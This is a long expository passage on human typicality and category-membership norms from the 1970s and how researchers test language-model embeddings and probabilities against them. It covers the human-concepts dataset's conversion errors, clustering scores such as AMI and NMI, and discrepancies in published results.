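Four of the five explanations held up across the borderline items. Acceptance was higher than typicality predicted for unfamiliar items and for technical members, and lower for technical non-members and for parts and associates. Whether an item belonged better to another category made no difference overall, but it lowered acceptance for man-made things such as furniture. All these effects were much smaller than that of typicality, which had a weight of 0.87 on a common scale. The next largest weight, for unfamiliarity,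 was 0.11. Together typicality and the four other factors accounted for 81% of the variation among the borderline items.

Hampton had formed his explanations by looking at the exceptions, and acknowledged that this risks explaining noise. The Chicago data partly guard against this because they came from new people, although the items were the same. His explanations were still incomplete, because the Chicago students' own membership judgments improved the prediction even after he had included every other factor.

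People's use of the word "technically" was a poor guide to what they knew. Some Chicago students marked the shark and the seahorse, which are both fish, as fish only in a technical sense, while others marked them as technically not fish. The students may have believed that biology has an answer without knowing it, or simply used both labels for doubtful cases.

Hampton also questioned what a typicality rating means for a non-member. It is odd to ask how typical Sydney is as an American city, because the question assumes that Sydney is one. People who have to answer may instead judge how much Sydney resembles typical American cities, ignoring its location, which determines whether it is one. Hampton called this account speculative, but it would explain why students give a whale a fairly high typicality rating as a fish even though most of them deny that it is one.

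### Whether a purpose removes the doubt

In ordinary life people classify things for a reason, but the Princeton students had no such reason. Someone might call a television furniture when planning the look of a living room but not when counting electrical sockets. The psychologists Nick Braisby and Bradley Franks argued that much of the apparent vagueness of categories comes from this lack of context, because each person assumes a different context. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh tested the idea in their 2006 study.

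They gave students in Chicago 24 items for each of eight categories. One group of 20 received no context. A second group was given a practical purpose, such as helping a department store list its stock so that staff could find things where they expected them. A third was given a technical purpose, such as advising a government agency on which crops to regulate as vegetables. All three groups repeated the task three to four weeks later.

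| | No context | Practical purpose | Technical purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers against the majority | 18.6% | 17.1% | 18.0% |
| Answers unchanged at the second session | 90% | 91% | 89% |
| Correlation of acceptance with typicality | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The experiment had more than a 97% chance of detecting a drop in disagreement of five percentage points, so a purpose of this kind could have had only a small effect, if any.

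The students may have skimmed the stories, so in a second experiment 40 others explained the situation aloud and spent a minute saying how they would approach the task. Disagreement stayed at 17% in the practical condition but rose to 21% in the technical condition. A third experiment let people choose between absolute and graded membership, and those with a technical purpose were no more likely to give absolute answers.

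The department store was an exception. Students who classified tools for the store disagreed with the majority 17% of the time, compared with 24% for those without a context. Those who classified furniture for the store tended to leave out electrical appliances, which most stores sell in another department. The store context brought to mind a familiar place where the items were already sorted. The study therefore shows that giving people a reason to classify, without a ready-made arrangement, leaves their doubt about borderline items roughly unchanged.

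### What changes when a student changes an answer

Most researchers have assumed that a person who changes an answer is applying the same idea of the category more or less strictly the second time. Verheyen and colleagues tested whether the idea itself can change. Philosophers and linguists use "degree vagueness" for doubt about how strictly to apply an idea and "criterial vagueness" for doubt about which idea to apply. Two people who both think sport means physical effort may still disagree over whether hiking takes enough of it. A third person, who thinks sport means competition and rules, will accept chess, which the other two would reject.

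Sixty students at Leuven in Belgium judged 132 pairs in Dutch twice, about a month apart. Three of the six categories were ordinary (fish, sports and tools), and three were improvised, such as things to rescue from a burning house. Students changed 16% of their answers for the ordinary categories and 19% for the improvised ones. These rates include changes to or from "unknown", which the Leuven students were allowed to answer. Only eight items, including trout, tennis and hammer, got the same answer from every student both times.

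The researchers then used a statistical model to sort students into two groups per category, according to which items they tended to accept. Of the students who changed any answer in a category between sessions, 17% moved to the other group for fish, 24% for sports and 28% for tools. These students' criteria seem to have changed, though this is inferred from their patterns of answers, not from direct evidence of what they had in mind. Most students who changed an answer stayed in the same group, which fits the older assumption that people vary in how strictly they apply one idea.

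Koriat and Sorka (2017) propose that such shifts could arise because people decide by calling to mind a few considerations about the item, one after another, and going with the side that most of them favour, rather than by looking up a stored answer. People of similar background draw on much the same considerations. For a car, nearly all of these favour "vehicle", so almost any sample of them leads to the same answer. For a parachute they are mixed, and a different sample a month later can reverse the decision.

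The account also predicts how confident people will be. Koriat and Sorka found that people who gave the majority answer were faster and more confident than people who gave the minority answer, and that the gap was wider for items on which more people agreed.

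## How the printed tables became a dataset for models

Researchers who wanted to calculate with the 1970s norms had to copy the numbers from print. Hampton entered all 492 published Princeton items into a statistics program for his 1998 article. Misra and colleagues later used all 565 words of Rosch's 1975 list to test language models, and the experiments in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) relied on the list's rank order. Shani and colleagues combined Rosch's two studies and the Princeton study in one public file, which they list among their paper's contributions.

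### What the file contains

Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues released the file as *human-concepts* (2025) on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. Each row has four fields: the word ("item"), the category name ("category"), the human judgment ("typicality_score") and the study the row came from ("subdataset").

| Subdataset | Items | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Rosch1973 | 48 | 8 |
| Rosch1975 | 552 | 10 |
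| McCloskey1978 | 449 | 18 |
| Total | 1,049 | 36 |

The rows below illustrate the format with averages from the printed norms, each on its original scale.

| item | category | typicality_score | subdataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| orange | fruit | 1.1 | Rosch1975 |
| raisin | fruit | 3.4 | Rosch1975 |
| tomato | fruit | 5.6 | Rosch1975 |
| parachute | vehicle | 4.38 | McCloskey1978 |

On the dataset's description page, Shani and colleagues define the score as a human rating but describe all three parts as "typicality rankings". The tomato's rating is 5.6, but its rank among about 50 fruits would be a much larger number. The difference between ratings and ranks has no effect on a Spearman correlation within one category, because the correlation converts ratings to ranks anyway. It matters when comparing items across categories, because the tenth-best fruit and the tenth-best toy may have quite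 different ratings.

### Items that went missing

McCloskey and Glucksberg tested 540 pairs but left 48 partly overlapping pairs out of the printed appendix. The file has 449 rows from their study, so the conversion lost another 43. Neither the paper nor the description page gives a rule for dropping them.

The 43 may have been clear non-members. The printed lists include pairs such as car and animal, or bee and bird, and Hampton found that, of the 482 pairs he analysed, students had accepted 38 less than 5% of the time. This is only a guess, since 38 is close to 43 but not equal to it, and removing repeated words could also have shortened the list.

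The choice of items can change a result even when the ratings stay the same. Hampton predicted membership from typicality, for example, and the correlation fell slightly, to 0.903, when he left out the 38 pairs that almost nobody accepted. Clear non-members are easy to predict, so a model's agreement with human typicality ratings would probably also fall without them.

Thirteen of the 565 words in Rosch's 1975 list are missing too. *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks* (2023) shortens the list differently, to between 42 and 54 words for each of Rosch's ten categories, or 540 at most in total. At least three groups have therefore scored models against "Rosch (1975)" using three different sets of words, and small differences between their results may come from the words rather than the models.

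In a checklist attached to their 2025 preprint, Shani and colleagues promised to release their code once a conference accepted the paper. ICLR, a machine learning conference, published the paper in 2026. If the code covers the conversion, it would be the natural place to look for the missing rules.

### Categories and citations that do not match

Shani and colleagues count 34 categories, but their three sources have 8, 10 and 18, which makes 36. Repeated names do not explain the difference, because the Princeton list shares seven names with Rosch's 1975 list and her own two lists overlap, leaving fewer than 30 different names in the file. The miscount does not affect their scores, because they clustered each study separately, using that study's own number of categories.

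In their main text, Shani and colleagues correctly attribute the 48 words of 1973 to Rosch's chapter *On the Internal Structure of Perceptual and Semantic Categories*. But in the table that lists clustering scores for each study, they cite her article *Natural Categories* from the same year, which is about colours and shapes and does not contain the word list. A third entry in their bibliography, *Prototype theory*, names the book that contains the chapter and seems to be a duplicate of the chapter's entry.

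### Scores that run in opposite directions

The best score is 1 on Rosch's scale and 10 on the Princeton one, so a score of 1.1 means an excellent example of a fruit in Rosch's study and a clear non-member in the Princeton study.

Shani and colleagues note beside their tables of correlations that higher human scores mean less typical items in all three studies. This is true of Rosch's printed numbers but not of McCloskey and Glucksberg's. It also doesn't fit the correlations, most of which are positive. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older sets of static embeddings, have correlations between 0.31 and 0.45 with the three studies. If higher scores meant less typical items, these embeddings would place a penguin closer to "bird" than a robin, which is hard to believe. More probably, someone reversed Rosch's numbers before calculating the correlations and the note is wrong.

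The description page does not indicate whether higher scores mean better or worse examples, so a user cannot tell from it whether the scores were reversed in the file or later in the analysis. The simplest check is to look up robin and bat, which Rosch used in both of her studies. If bat has the higher score, higher scores still mean worse examples.

Combining the studies requires putting their ratings on a common scale. Subtracting a Rosch average from 7 and dividing the result by 6 gives a number from 0 for the worst example to 1 for the best. For a Princeton average, one subtracts 1 and divides by 9. The orange then scores 0.98, the tomato 0.23 and the parachute 0.38.

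Even so, the parachute is not necessarily a better example of a vehicle than the tomato is of a fruit, because raters may use the scale differently for different categories. Hampton corrected the Princeton ratings for this, but the description page doesn't mention a correction.

### Membership without the votes

Shani and colleagues write that the Princeton data include "membership certainty ratings". The Princeton students never rated their certainty. McCloskey and Glucksberg instead published the students' yes-or-no votes and changed answers, and the released file has no field for either. Its row for the parachute gives the typicality of 4.38 but omits the 52% who accepted it as a vehicle and the 30% who changed their minds.

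Every item has a category label, which the description page defines as "human-assigned". That term is misleading for many Princeton items. The experimenters paired whale with fish and orange juice with fruit to find out whether students would accept the pairs, and most students rejected whale as a fish. If these pairs are among the 449, their rows read "whale, fish" and "orange juice, fruit", just as the row for apple reads "apple, fruit".

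A clustering test treats these labels as correct. A model that grouped the whale with the animals, another of the 18 Princeton categories, would agree with most of the students and still lose points. The bat on Rosch's bird list poses a similar problem, but her students never voted on membership, so there are no votes to correct the label with.

The record does exist for the Princeton items. Adding a column with the share of yes answers would let users drop the items that most students rejected, or study the doubtful ones separately, as Hampton did. Other compilers have kept more than one score. Cultural Cartography's *category typicality*, a file of 3,033 rows that merges two newer sets of norms, has nine columns, including how often people named each word and how fast they responded.

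### One word in several rows

"Stove" appears twice in the Princeton appendix, once as furniture and once as a kitchen utensil. A static embedding gives both rows the same vector, so k-means puts them in the same group and at least one must disagree with its label, which rules out a perfect score. "Squash" raises a similar difficulty. Shani and colleagues mention it as one of Rosch's less typical fruits, but cooks treat it as a vegetable, and the word also names a sport.

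To measure how ambiguous their words were, Shani and colleagues looked them up in WordNet, a database that lists the senses of English words. The median word had two senses and the average was 3.47. "Running" had 52, and "saw" and "block" had 28 each. They concluded that ambiguity probably did not distort their results, because most words had only one or two senses.

The median also means that at least half of the words have more than one sense. Rosch's students read "saw" on a page headed with the category name, among dozens of other tools, but the models had no such help. The heading gave the students context, although Shani and colleagues chose static embeddings partly because they regard the words in such experiments as free of context. Their main test of contextual embeddings also left out the category, putting each word into a sentence such as "This is a saw".

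The WordNet count also seems inconsistent with the list itself. Shani and colleagues counted senses for 943 words and left out 141 that WordNet does not contain, for a total of 1,084 words. But the file has only 1,049 rows, and it should have even fewer distinct words, since words such as robin appear in more than one study.

### Are the classic data better?

Shani and colleagues prefer the classic norms partly because crowdsourced data can be noisy. They also argue that the expert-curated norms reflect "deep cognitive patterns rather than superficial associations".

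The point about noise has some merit, since Rosch's averages were highly reliable. But much of that reliability comes from averaging over 209 people, and an online study with as many raters per word would also remove much of its noise. Shani and colleagues do not compare the old ratings with any crowdsourced set.

Superficial associations are easy to find in the old data. Shoes are on Rosch's list of weapons, and the Princeton typicality ratings of orange juice and fever probably partly reflect their association with fruit and disease. Experts designed the lists and instructions, but the associations came from the participants.

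Even a table with little noise may not be valid for other people. *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks* compares Rosch's ratings with ones that Morrow and Duffy published in 2005, based on 54 people in Britain. Seven categories appear in both sets. On the words they share, the average rank correlation within a category was 0.656 between Rosch's students and the younger British adults, and 0.574 between her students and the older ones. The two British age groups correlated with each other at 0.857.

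The two studies differ in date, country, number of raters and procedure, so comparing them cannot show which difference lowered the agreement, and it does not test the claim about crowdsourcing. It does show that one group's average ratings can be precise and still predict another group's only moderately well. To test the crowdsourcing claim directly, researchers could ask online raters to judge Rosch's own words under her instructions, with as many raters per word as she had, and compare how well random halves of each group agree.

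## Testing whether model clusters match the human categories

The simplest test on the combined file uses only the category labels, not the ratings. If a model represents meanings roughly as people do, its embeddings of robin, sparrow and owl should lie close together and some way from those of apple and pear. Shani and colleagues checked this with k-means clustering.

### Sorting the words

K-means starts from random centres, so different runs can produce different groups. The researchers therefore ran it 100 times for each study and averaged the scores.

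K-means normally uses straight-line distance, whereas cosine similarity depends only on direction. In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, bird was at (2, 1) and penguin at (1, 3). A word at (6, 3) would have a cosine similarity of 1 with bird but be twice as far from it as penguin is. Researchers can remove this difference by scaling all embeddings to the same length before clustering. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) applies the same kind of test to emotion labels and clusters normalized embeddings.

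Language models also split many rarer words into pieces, each with its own embedding. "Titmouse", for example, might become "tit" and "mouse". Researchers have to combine each word's embeddings into one, usually by averaging them, before they can cluster the words.

### Scoring the match

K-means does not name its groups, so nobody can simply count how many birds ended up in the "bird" group. Researchers instead measure how much an item's group reveals about its category. Suppose a model sorts four birds and four fruits into two groups and puts one fruit among the birds:

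| | Birds | Fruits |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 4 | 1 |
| Second group | 0 | 3 |

The mutual information of the two groupings is the sum of one term for each filled cell. Each term is the cell's share of all items, multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of that share to the share expected if group and category were unrelated. Birds in the first group make up 4/8 of the items, and their expected share is 5/8 × 4/8, or 0.3125, so their term is 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.3125) = 0.34. The terms for the misplaced fruit and the other three fruits are −0.17 and 0.38, which brings the total to 0.55 bits. A perfect sorting would give 1 bit, the amount needed to tell whether an item is a bird or a fruit.

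Researchers divide the mutual information by the average entropy of the two groupings so that they can compare lists of different sizes. Entropy measures the uncertainty about which group a randomly chosen item belongs to. It is 1 bit for the two equal categories and 0.95 bits for the groups of five and three, which average 0.98, so the normalized mutual information (NMI) is 0.55 ÷ 0.98 = 0.56.

NMI gives credit for luck. Putting each of the eight items in a group of its own would reveal nothing about birds and fruits, but its NMI would be 0.5. As the documentation page for scikit-learn's *adjusted_mutual_info_score*, a function in a widely used software library, explains, mutual information generally rises with the number of groups even when they share no more real information. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) therefore subtracts the amount expected by chance:

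AMI = (MI − E) ÷ (H − E)

Here MI is the mutual information, H is the average entropy and E is the average MI over all ways of dividing the items into groups of the same sizes. There are 56 ways to divide eight items into a group of five and a group of three. Eight of them give an MI of 0.55 bits and the other 48 give 0.05, so E is 0.12. The AMI is then 0.43 ÷ 0.86 = 0.50.

One mistake in eight halves the score because the list is so short. But with ten categories of 55 words each, about the size of Rosch's 1975 list, a model that misplaced one word would still score above 0.99.

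Some researchers divide by the larger of the two entropies instead of their average, which lowers the AMI in the example to 0.49. This was scikit-learn's default until version 0.22, so programs written for different versions can give slightly different results. The adjusted Rand index (ARI), a related measure, counts the pairs of items that both groupings put together or both keep apart. It also corrects for chance, and in the example it is 0.49.

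### Results for more than 40 models

Shani and colleagues tested more than 40 models and report that all matched the human categories better than chance. The average AMI was about 0.45 for static embeddings and about 0.55 for contextual embeddings at each model's best layer. BERT-large, a 2018 Google model with 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), scored 0.60, level with models up to 200 times its size. The much simpler Word2Vec and GloVe scored almost as high.

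Random groups score about 0 on average, and on a long list even a score of 0.05 may be statistically significant, so beating chance is a modest achievement. Scores around 0.5 would be more impressive, because k-means never sees the category names.

The figure for the best layer is somewhat too high, because Shani and colleagues chose the layer by its score on the test itself. Suppose a model has 30 layers, each with a true AMI of 0.50, and random error typically shifts each measured score by 0.03. If the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 0.56 on average. Neighbouring layers resemble one another, so the real inflation is probably smaller. The inflation also favours large models, which usually have more layers to choose from, over Word2Vec and GloVe, which offer no choice of layer. Choosing the layer on some categories and reporting its score on others would remove the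 problem.

### An appendix that does not fit

In an appendix, Shani and colleagues list the AMI of static embeddings for 33 models, separately for each study. The table below shows seven of these models.

| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | Princeton 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| DeBERTa-large | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| T5-large | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
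| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Qwen1.5 (72B) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

DeBERTa's 0.29 is the highest of the table's 99 scores, and about four in five are below 0.1. The smallest Qwen2.5 model scored −0.02 on Rosch's 1975 list, so not every model beat chance on every list. The table's caption cites the main paper for the aggregated results, but no average of these scores could be 0.45. The same numbers appeared in the 2025 preprint. Perhaps Shani and her co-authors redid the analysis for the conference version and left the old table in.

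Another column, NMI, contains many negative numbers, down to −0.07. NMI cannot be negative, because mutual information and entropy never are. It also cannot be lower than AMI when both use the same entropy, because AMI subtracts the same amount from the top and bottom of a fraction below 1, which makes it smaller. Yet BERT-large has a listed NMI of 0.17 on Rosch's 1975 list and an AMI of 0.27.

Rosch's 1973 list gives the clearest sign of an error. Sorting its 48 words at random into eight groups of six would produce an NMI of about 0.30, but the highest entry for that list is 0.19, and most are below 0.05. The values therefore appear to be already corrected for chance, and the heading is probably wrong. The published version still describes the column as normalized mutual information.

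### A partial replication

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated the test on the same file with eight models. They used k-medoids, a variant of k-means in which each group's centre is one of the items, and the version of AMI that divides by the larger entropy. For contextual embeddings, they put each word into the sentence "This is a …", as Shani and colleagues had done, and averaged the embeddings of the word's pieces.

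| | Models | Static embeddings | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shani and colleagues, main text | more than 40 | about 0.45 on average | about 0.55 on average |
| Shani and colleagues, appendix | 33 | −0.02 to 0.29 | – |
| Bolik and colleagues | 8 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.30 to 0.49 |

Bolik and colleagues' low static scores are consistent with the original study's appendix but not with its main text, although they describe the scores as consistent with the study. Their method differed, but the choice of entropy alone is unlikely to explain the gap with the main text. Mistral 7B, which both teams tested, scored 0.11 in the replication and 0.01 to 0.04 in the appendix. The static embeddings of recent models therefore probably match the human categories only weakly.

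The contextual embeddings scored much higher, between 0.30 and 0.49 compared with about 0.1. This rise is too large to come from picking the best layer alone, so the model's layers do seem to bring members of a category closer together. Size again made little difference. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, reached 0.47, and the largest, with 27 billion, reached 0.40.

Bolik and colleagues also measured similarity with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that breaks an embedding down into a long list of features, of which only a few are active for any word. They compared words by the share of active features they had in common, hoping to come closer to human concepts, but this generally did not work. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best AMI was 0.30 with features and 0.43 with ordinary embeddings, although features did slightly better for some Gemma models. The scores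 from this test therefore do not depend only on cosine similarity.

### Encoders and decoders

BERT is an encoder. It reads a whole text at once and is trained to guess hidden words from the words on both sides. Llama, Qwen and most other current language models are decoders, which learn to predict the next word from the earlier ones. Shani and colleagues found that encoders agreed with the human categories better than much larger decoders did, and suggest that understanding and generation rely on different mechanisms.

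Encoders and decoders also differ in their training data, which might explain the gap. To test this, Shani and colleagues compared the four model families they could match on training data, which were GPT, Pythia, Cerebras and T5. The encoder models again scored higher. However, GPT, Pythia and Cerebras are all decoders, so the encoder result depends on T5, which has both an encoder and a decoder. BERT was not included. Shani and colleagues acknowledge that this test cannot rule out every other explanation.

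The results in the appendix are also less clear-cut than those in the main text. BERT-large has the best average of the 33 models, at 0.21. But the other two encoders, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, average 0.14 and 0.13, about the same as Gemma 2 (9B), a decoder, at 0.14. The encoders are clearly ahead only on Rosch's 1975 list.

The way models split text might also matter. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that some entries in RoBERTa's vocabulary stand for a word that follows a space. Many decoders have similar vocabularies, so "robin" typed without a space before it can be split into several pieces or matched to a different entry from the one the model uses mid-sentence. BERT's vocabulary does not mark spaces this way, so a test on bare words would favour it. Shani and colleagues found that the vocabularies of different models share most of their words, and argue that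 differences in splitting alone cannot explain the results. However, this overlap does not guarantee that each test word was a single entry in every model.

The good results of Word2Vec and GloVe, which cannot process sentences, also count against the idea that agreement with human categories requires a mechanism for understanding. Like BERT, they learn from the words on both sides of a word, and they give each word a single embedding. In a decoder, by contrast, the embedding of "robin" at the later layers has to help predict the next word, which may have little to do with birds. If this explains the gap, the gap reflects where in the model researchers look for the category more than whether the model has it.

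### How the groups form during training

The Allen Institute for AI has published copies of its decoder OLMo-7B from many points in its training. Shani and colleagues ran the clustering test on 57 of them. Agreement with the human categories rose quickly early in training and slowly after that, while the best agreement moved from layer 28, near the output, towards the middle of the network.

They interpret this as two phases, in which the model first forms concepts and then reorganizes where it processes them. The rapid early rise is the firmer finding, since the overall trend is clear even though the scores of individual copies fluctuate. The movement of the peak is harder to interpret, because small fluctuations can decide which layer scores highest when several have nearly the same score. Three other measures, of how many dimensions the embeddings use and how concentrated their values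 are, changed in the same two phases. They support a reorganization but do not measure agreement with human categories. All of this evidence comes from one model.

### When the model is right and the label is wrong

The test treats every printed label as correct, including the one that lists the bat as a bird. Rosch's 1975 list has no category for mammals, so even if a model's embeddings separate bats from birds, k-means must assign the bat to some group, and any group except the birds counts as a mistake. Each such word lowers the score only slightly, but the Princeton list has a more general problem. Its categories include animals as well as birds, fish and insects, and k-means assigns each word to only one cluster, so it cannot put a robin in both the birds and the animals.

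Fixing the number of groups creates another kind of disagreement. A model that has to sort 20 birds, 20 fruits and 20 vegetables into three groups might separate songbirds from other birds and put all the fruits and vegetables together as produce. Each group makes sense, but the AMI would be only about 0.6. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* deals with this by also trying every number of groups from 2 to 35 and checking how well separated and stable the groups are at each.

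Volunteers sorting Rosch's 552 words into ten groups of their own choosing would surely not reproduce her categories exactly, so their average AMI would be a fairer target for a model than a perfect score of 1. Nobody has published human scores for these lists.

A low score does not show that a model lacks the categories either. K-means uses every dimension of an embedding, and the largest differences between embeddings may have nothing to do with categories. When *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) sorted all 50,265 entries in RoBERTa's vocabulary into 200 groups, many groups contained words with related meanings. But others held only words of one grammatical type, such as nouns or verbs, and 59 held only word fragments and special symbols. Information about birds and fruits may be present in a few dimensions that have little effect on the clusters, and a classifier trained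 on labelled examples might find it.

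## Testing whether models reproduce typicality

A model can get a perfect score on a clustering test by putting robins and penguins in the same group, whether or not it treats robins as better examples of birds. To test for typicality, researchers need a number from the model for each item, so they can compare its ranking of the items with people's. They have taken these numbers from the similarity between embeddings, the probability the model gives to a word, and the ratings it gives when asked.

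The resulting correlations with human ratings range from about zero to above 0.6. The studies also differ in their models, norms and ways of calculating the correlation, so the method alone does not explain the range.

### Similarity between embeddings

Shani and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between each item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated these similarities with the human ratings. They did this first with static embeddings. The table gives the results for nine of their 33 models.

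| Model | Rosch 1973 (48 items) | Rosch 1975 (552 items) | Princeton 1978 (449 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| GloVe | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| T5-large | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| DeBERTa-large | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
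| RoBERTa-large | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |

On Rosch's 1975 list, 27 of the 33 models scored below 0.2. The best results came from Word2Vec, GloVe, BERT and CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match pictures with captions. Shani and colleagues tested only the half of CLIP that reads text. It scored 0.53, the highest of any model, but on the shortest list, for which Rosch deliberately chose very good, middling and very poor examples. That list has only 48 items, so the uncertainty range is about 0.3 to 0.7. On the longer lists, CLIP did no better than Word2Vec.

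As with the clusters, Shani and colleagues attribute the pattern to the difference between models that learn to represent words and models that learn to predict the next one. RoBERTa and DeBERTa again don't fit this explanation well, because both are encoders but scored no better than many decoders.

The researchers then repeated the test with contextual embeddings, taken from the layer at which each model's clusters had best matched the human categories. They put the category name into the same sentence frame as the items. They report that correlations at this layer were systematically weaker, and conclude that the layer that best separates categories poorly preserves the typicality order within them.

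Their figures support this only for some models. BERT's score on Rosch's 1975 list fell from 0.28 to 0.15, and the CLIP encoder's fell from 0.32 to 0.06. But of the 30 models with a score at both layers on that list, 15 fell, 13 rose and two stayed the same. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, rose from 0.04 to 0.14. The models that did well at the input lost most of their advantage at the later layer, while among the others, which had scored low at the input, some rose and some fell.

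### One correlation over all the items

Shani and colleagues describe their measure as an item's similarity to the category name in the main text, but as its similarity to the centre of a cluster in the captions of the result tables. The two can differ a good deal. For example, if k-means has put half the birds in a cluster with the toys, the centre of that cluster represents "bird" poorly.

It is also unclear whether the correlations measure typicality within categories at all. The tables mark a correlation with an asterisk if it is statistically significant, and the size needed for significance depends on how many items went into the calculation. For a single correlation over a whole dataset, it is about 0.083 with 552 items, 0.093 with 449 and 0.285 with 48. The asterisks match these thresholds:

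| Dataset | Smallest correlation with an asterisk | Largest without one | Threshold for one correlation over all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosch 1973 | 0.301 | 0.280 | 0.285 |
| Rosch 1975 | 0.084 | 0.082 | 0.083 |
| Princeton 1978 | 0.096 | 0.088 | 0.093 |

Shani and colleagues therefore seem to have ranked all the items of a dataset together, birds among vegetables and tools, rather than averaging a separate correlation for each category. On the two longer lists, the threshold for an asterisk would be nearly the same with either method, so the asterisks there don't show which one they used. On the 48-item list, the threshold for an average would be about 0.31, and a correlation of 0.301 would not have received an asterisk. This is thin evidence for a single pooled correlation.

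Pooling matters because categories differ in ways unrelated to typicality. The figures in this example are invented, and a higher rating means a better example of the category.

| Item | Category | Human rating | Cosine in model A | Cosine in model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | bird | 6.9 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| eagle | bird | 6.5 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| owl | bird | 6.0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| doll | toy | 5.8 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
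| puzzle | toy | 5.0 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| drum | toy | 4.2 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Within each category, birds and toys, Model A ranks the items exactly as people do, so both correlations are 1. But it gives every toy a higher cosine than any bird, whereas people rated every bird above every toy. When the six items are ranked together, each is three places away from its human rank, so the squared differences add up to 54 and ρ = 1 − 6 × 54 ÷ (6 × 35) = −0.54. Model B reverses the human order within each category, a correlation of −1, but its cosines are higher for birds than for toys. Its squared differences add up to 16, so its pooled correlation is 0.54.

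Real categories could easily differ in their average cosine and average human rating. The cosine between "tool" and a particular tool depends partly on how else people use the word "tool", and the average rating depends on how many odd items the experimenter put on the list. A correlation pooled across categories can therefore understate or overstate how well a model reproduces typicality.

The error may be small in practice. *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks* calculates one correlation per category and reports an average of 0.34 for Word2Vec on Rosch's 1975 norms, while Shani and colleagues report 0.35. But this comparison covers only one model, and Shani and colleagues do not list their scores by category.

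### Newer norms, and models that learn from pictures

Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024) made the broadest comparison by category in *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* They calculated a Spearman correlation for each of 27 categories from recent production norms and averaged the results. For every language model, they compared each item's embedding with the average embedding of all the items in its category. Using the embedding of the category name instead gave comparable results, which suggests that the ambiguity in Shani and colleagues' description may matter less than it seems. However, Vemuri and colleagues averaged over the true members of a category, not a k-means cluster.

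| Model | Average correlation over 27 categories |
|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.43 |
| MPNet | 0.42 |
| GloVe | 0.42 |
| T5 (four sizes) | 0.33 to 0.41 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | 0.30 |
| RoBERTa-large (sentence version) | 0.27 |
| Word2Vec | 0.22 |
| XLNet | 0.09 |

GloVe did as well as MiniLM and MPNet, two much newer and more complex small models that give similar sentences similar embeddings. It also did far better than Word2Vec, although Word2Vec did slightly better in the tests by Shani and colleagues.

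A likely reason for the reversal is that the newer norms measure typicality differently, as the proportion of 250 people who named an item within 30 seconds of hearing the category. Uyeda and Mandler found that this kind of production frequency matches rated typicality only moderately well. The two studies probably also used GloVe embeddings trained on different texts; those in the 2024 study were trained on Twitter posts.

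Vemuri and colleagues also tested models that classify photographs. For each item, they averaged the embeddings of at least 20 pictures. The best of these models reached a correlation of only 0.15. Using one picture per item made the scores erratic. For birds, one model's correlation ranged from −0.25 to 0.47, depending on which pictures the program chose.

Combining MiniLM with AlexNet, an early picture classifier, raised the average to 0.50. Part of this gain is automatic, because the researchers weighted the two models' scores to best match the human data in each category, then tested the result on the same items. Adding a second set of scores can hardly make such a fit worse, even if those scores are useless.

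CLIP scored 0.41 when the researchers used its text embeddings alone, and adding its picture embeddings did not change the score. CLIP's good results in both studies therefore come from its text embeddings. Learning from captions may help because captions name visible objects, though neither study tested this.

### The probability of a word

Language models predict words, so researchers can also measure the probability a model assigns to a category name after an item. Misra and colleagues did this in 2021 with the 565 items of Rosch's 1975 list. They gave each model the beginning of a sentence, such as "A robin is a", and recorded the probability that the next word was "bird". If a model gives "bird" a probability of 2% after "A robin is a" and 0.5% after "A penguin is a", the robin counts as more typical. The design imitates Rosch's sentence verification task, with probability in place of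 response speed.

They had a practical reason for predicting the category instead of the item. RoBERTa splits "ostrich" into "ostr" and "ich". After "ostr", the model gives "ich" a probability close to 1, which would inflate the probability of the whole word. Since the predicted word is the same for every item in a category, its length and frequency cannot affect the ranking within the category.

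The correlations with Rosch's ratings ranged from 0.24 to 0.41. Except in the ALBERT family, larger models usually did better. Misra and colleagues also split each category into a more typical and a less typical half. All the models gave the more typical half higher probabilities, but the gap was smaller than in the human ratings.

For comparison, they built a 5-gram model, which predicts a word from the four words before it by counting sequences in Wikipedia. "A robin is a bird" is five words long, so this model can succeed by having counted that sentence or similar ones. Its correlation was the lowest, but several neural models did only slightly better. Much of the agreement with people may therefore come from how often writers put certain words together.

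A second experiment was meant to be harder to pass by counting. People are more willing to believe that all birds have an unfamiliar property after learning that robins have it than after learning that penguins do. Misra and colleagues made up properties with nonsense words, such as "can dax", and measured the probability each model assigned to "All birds can dax" after "Robins can dax". They used 12,180 such pairs.

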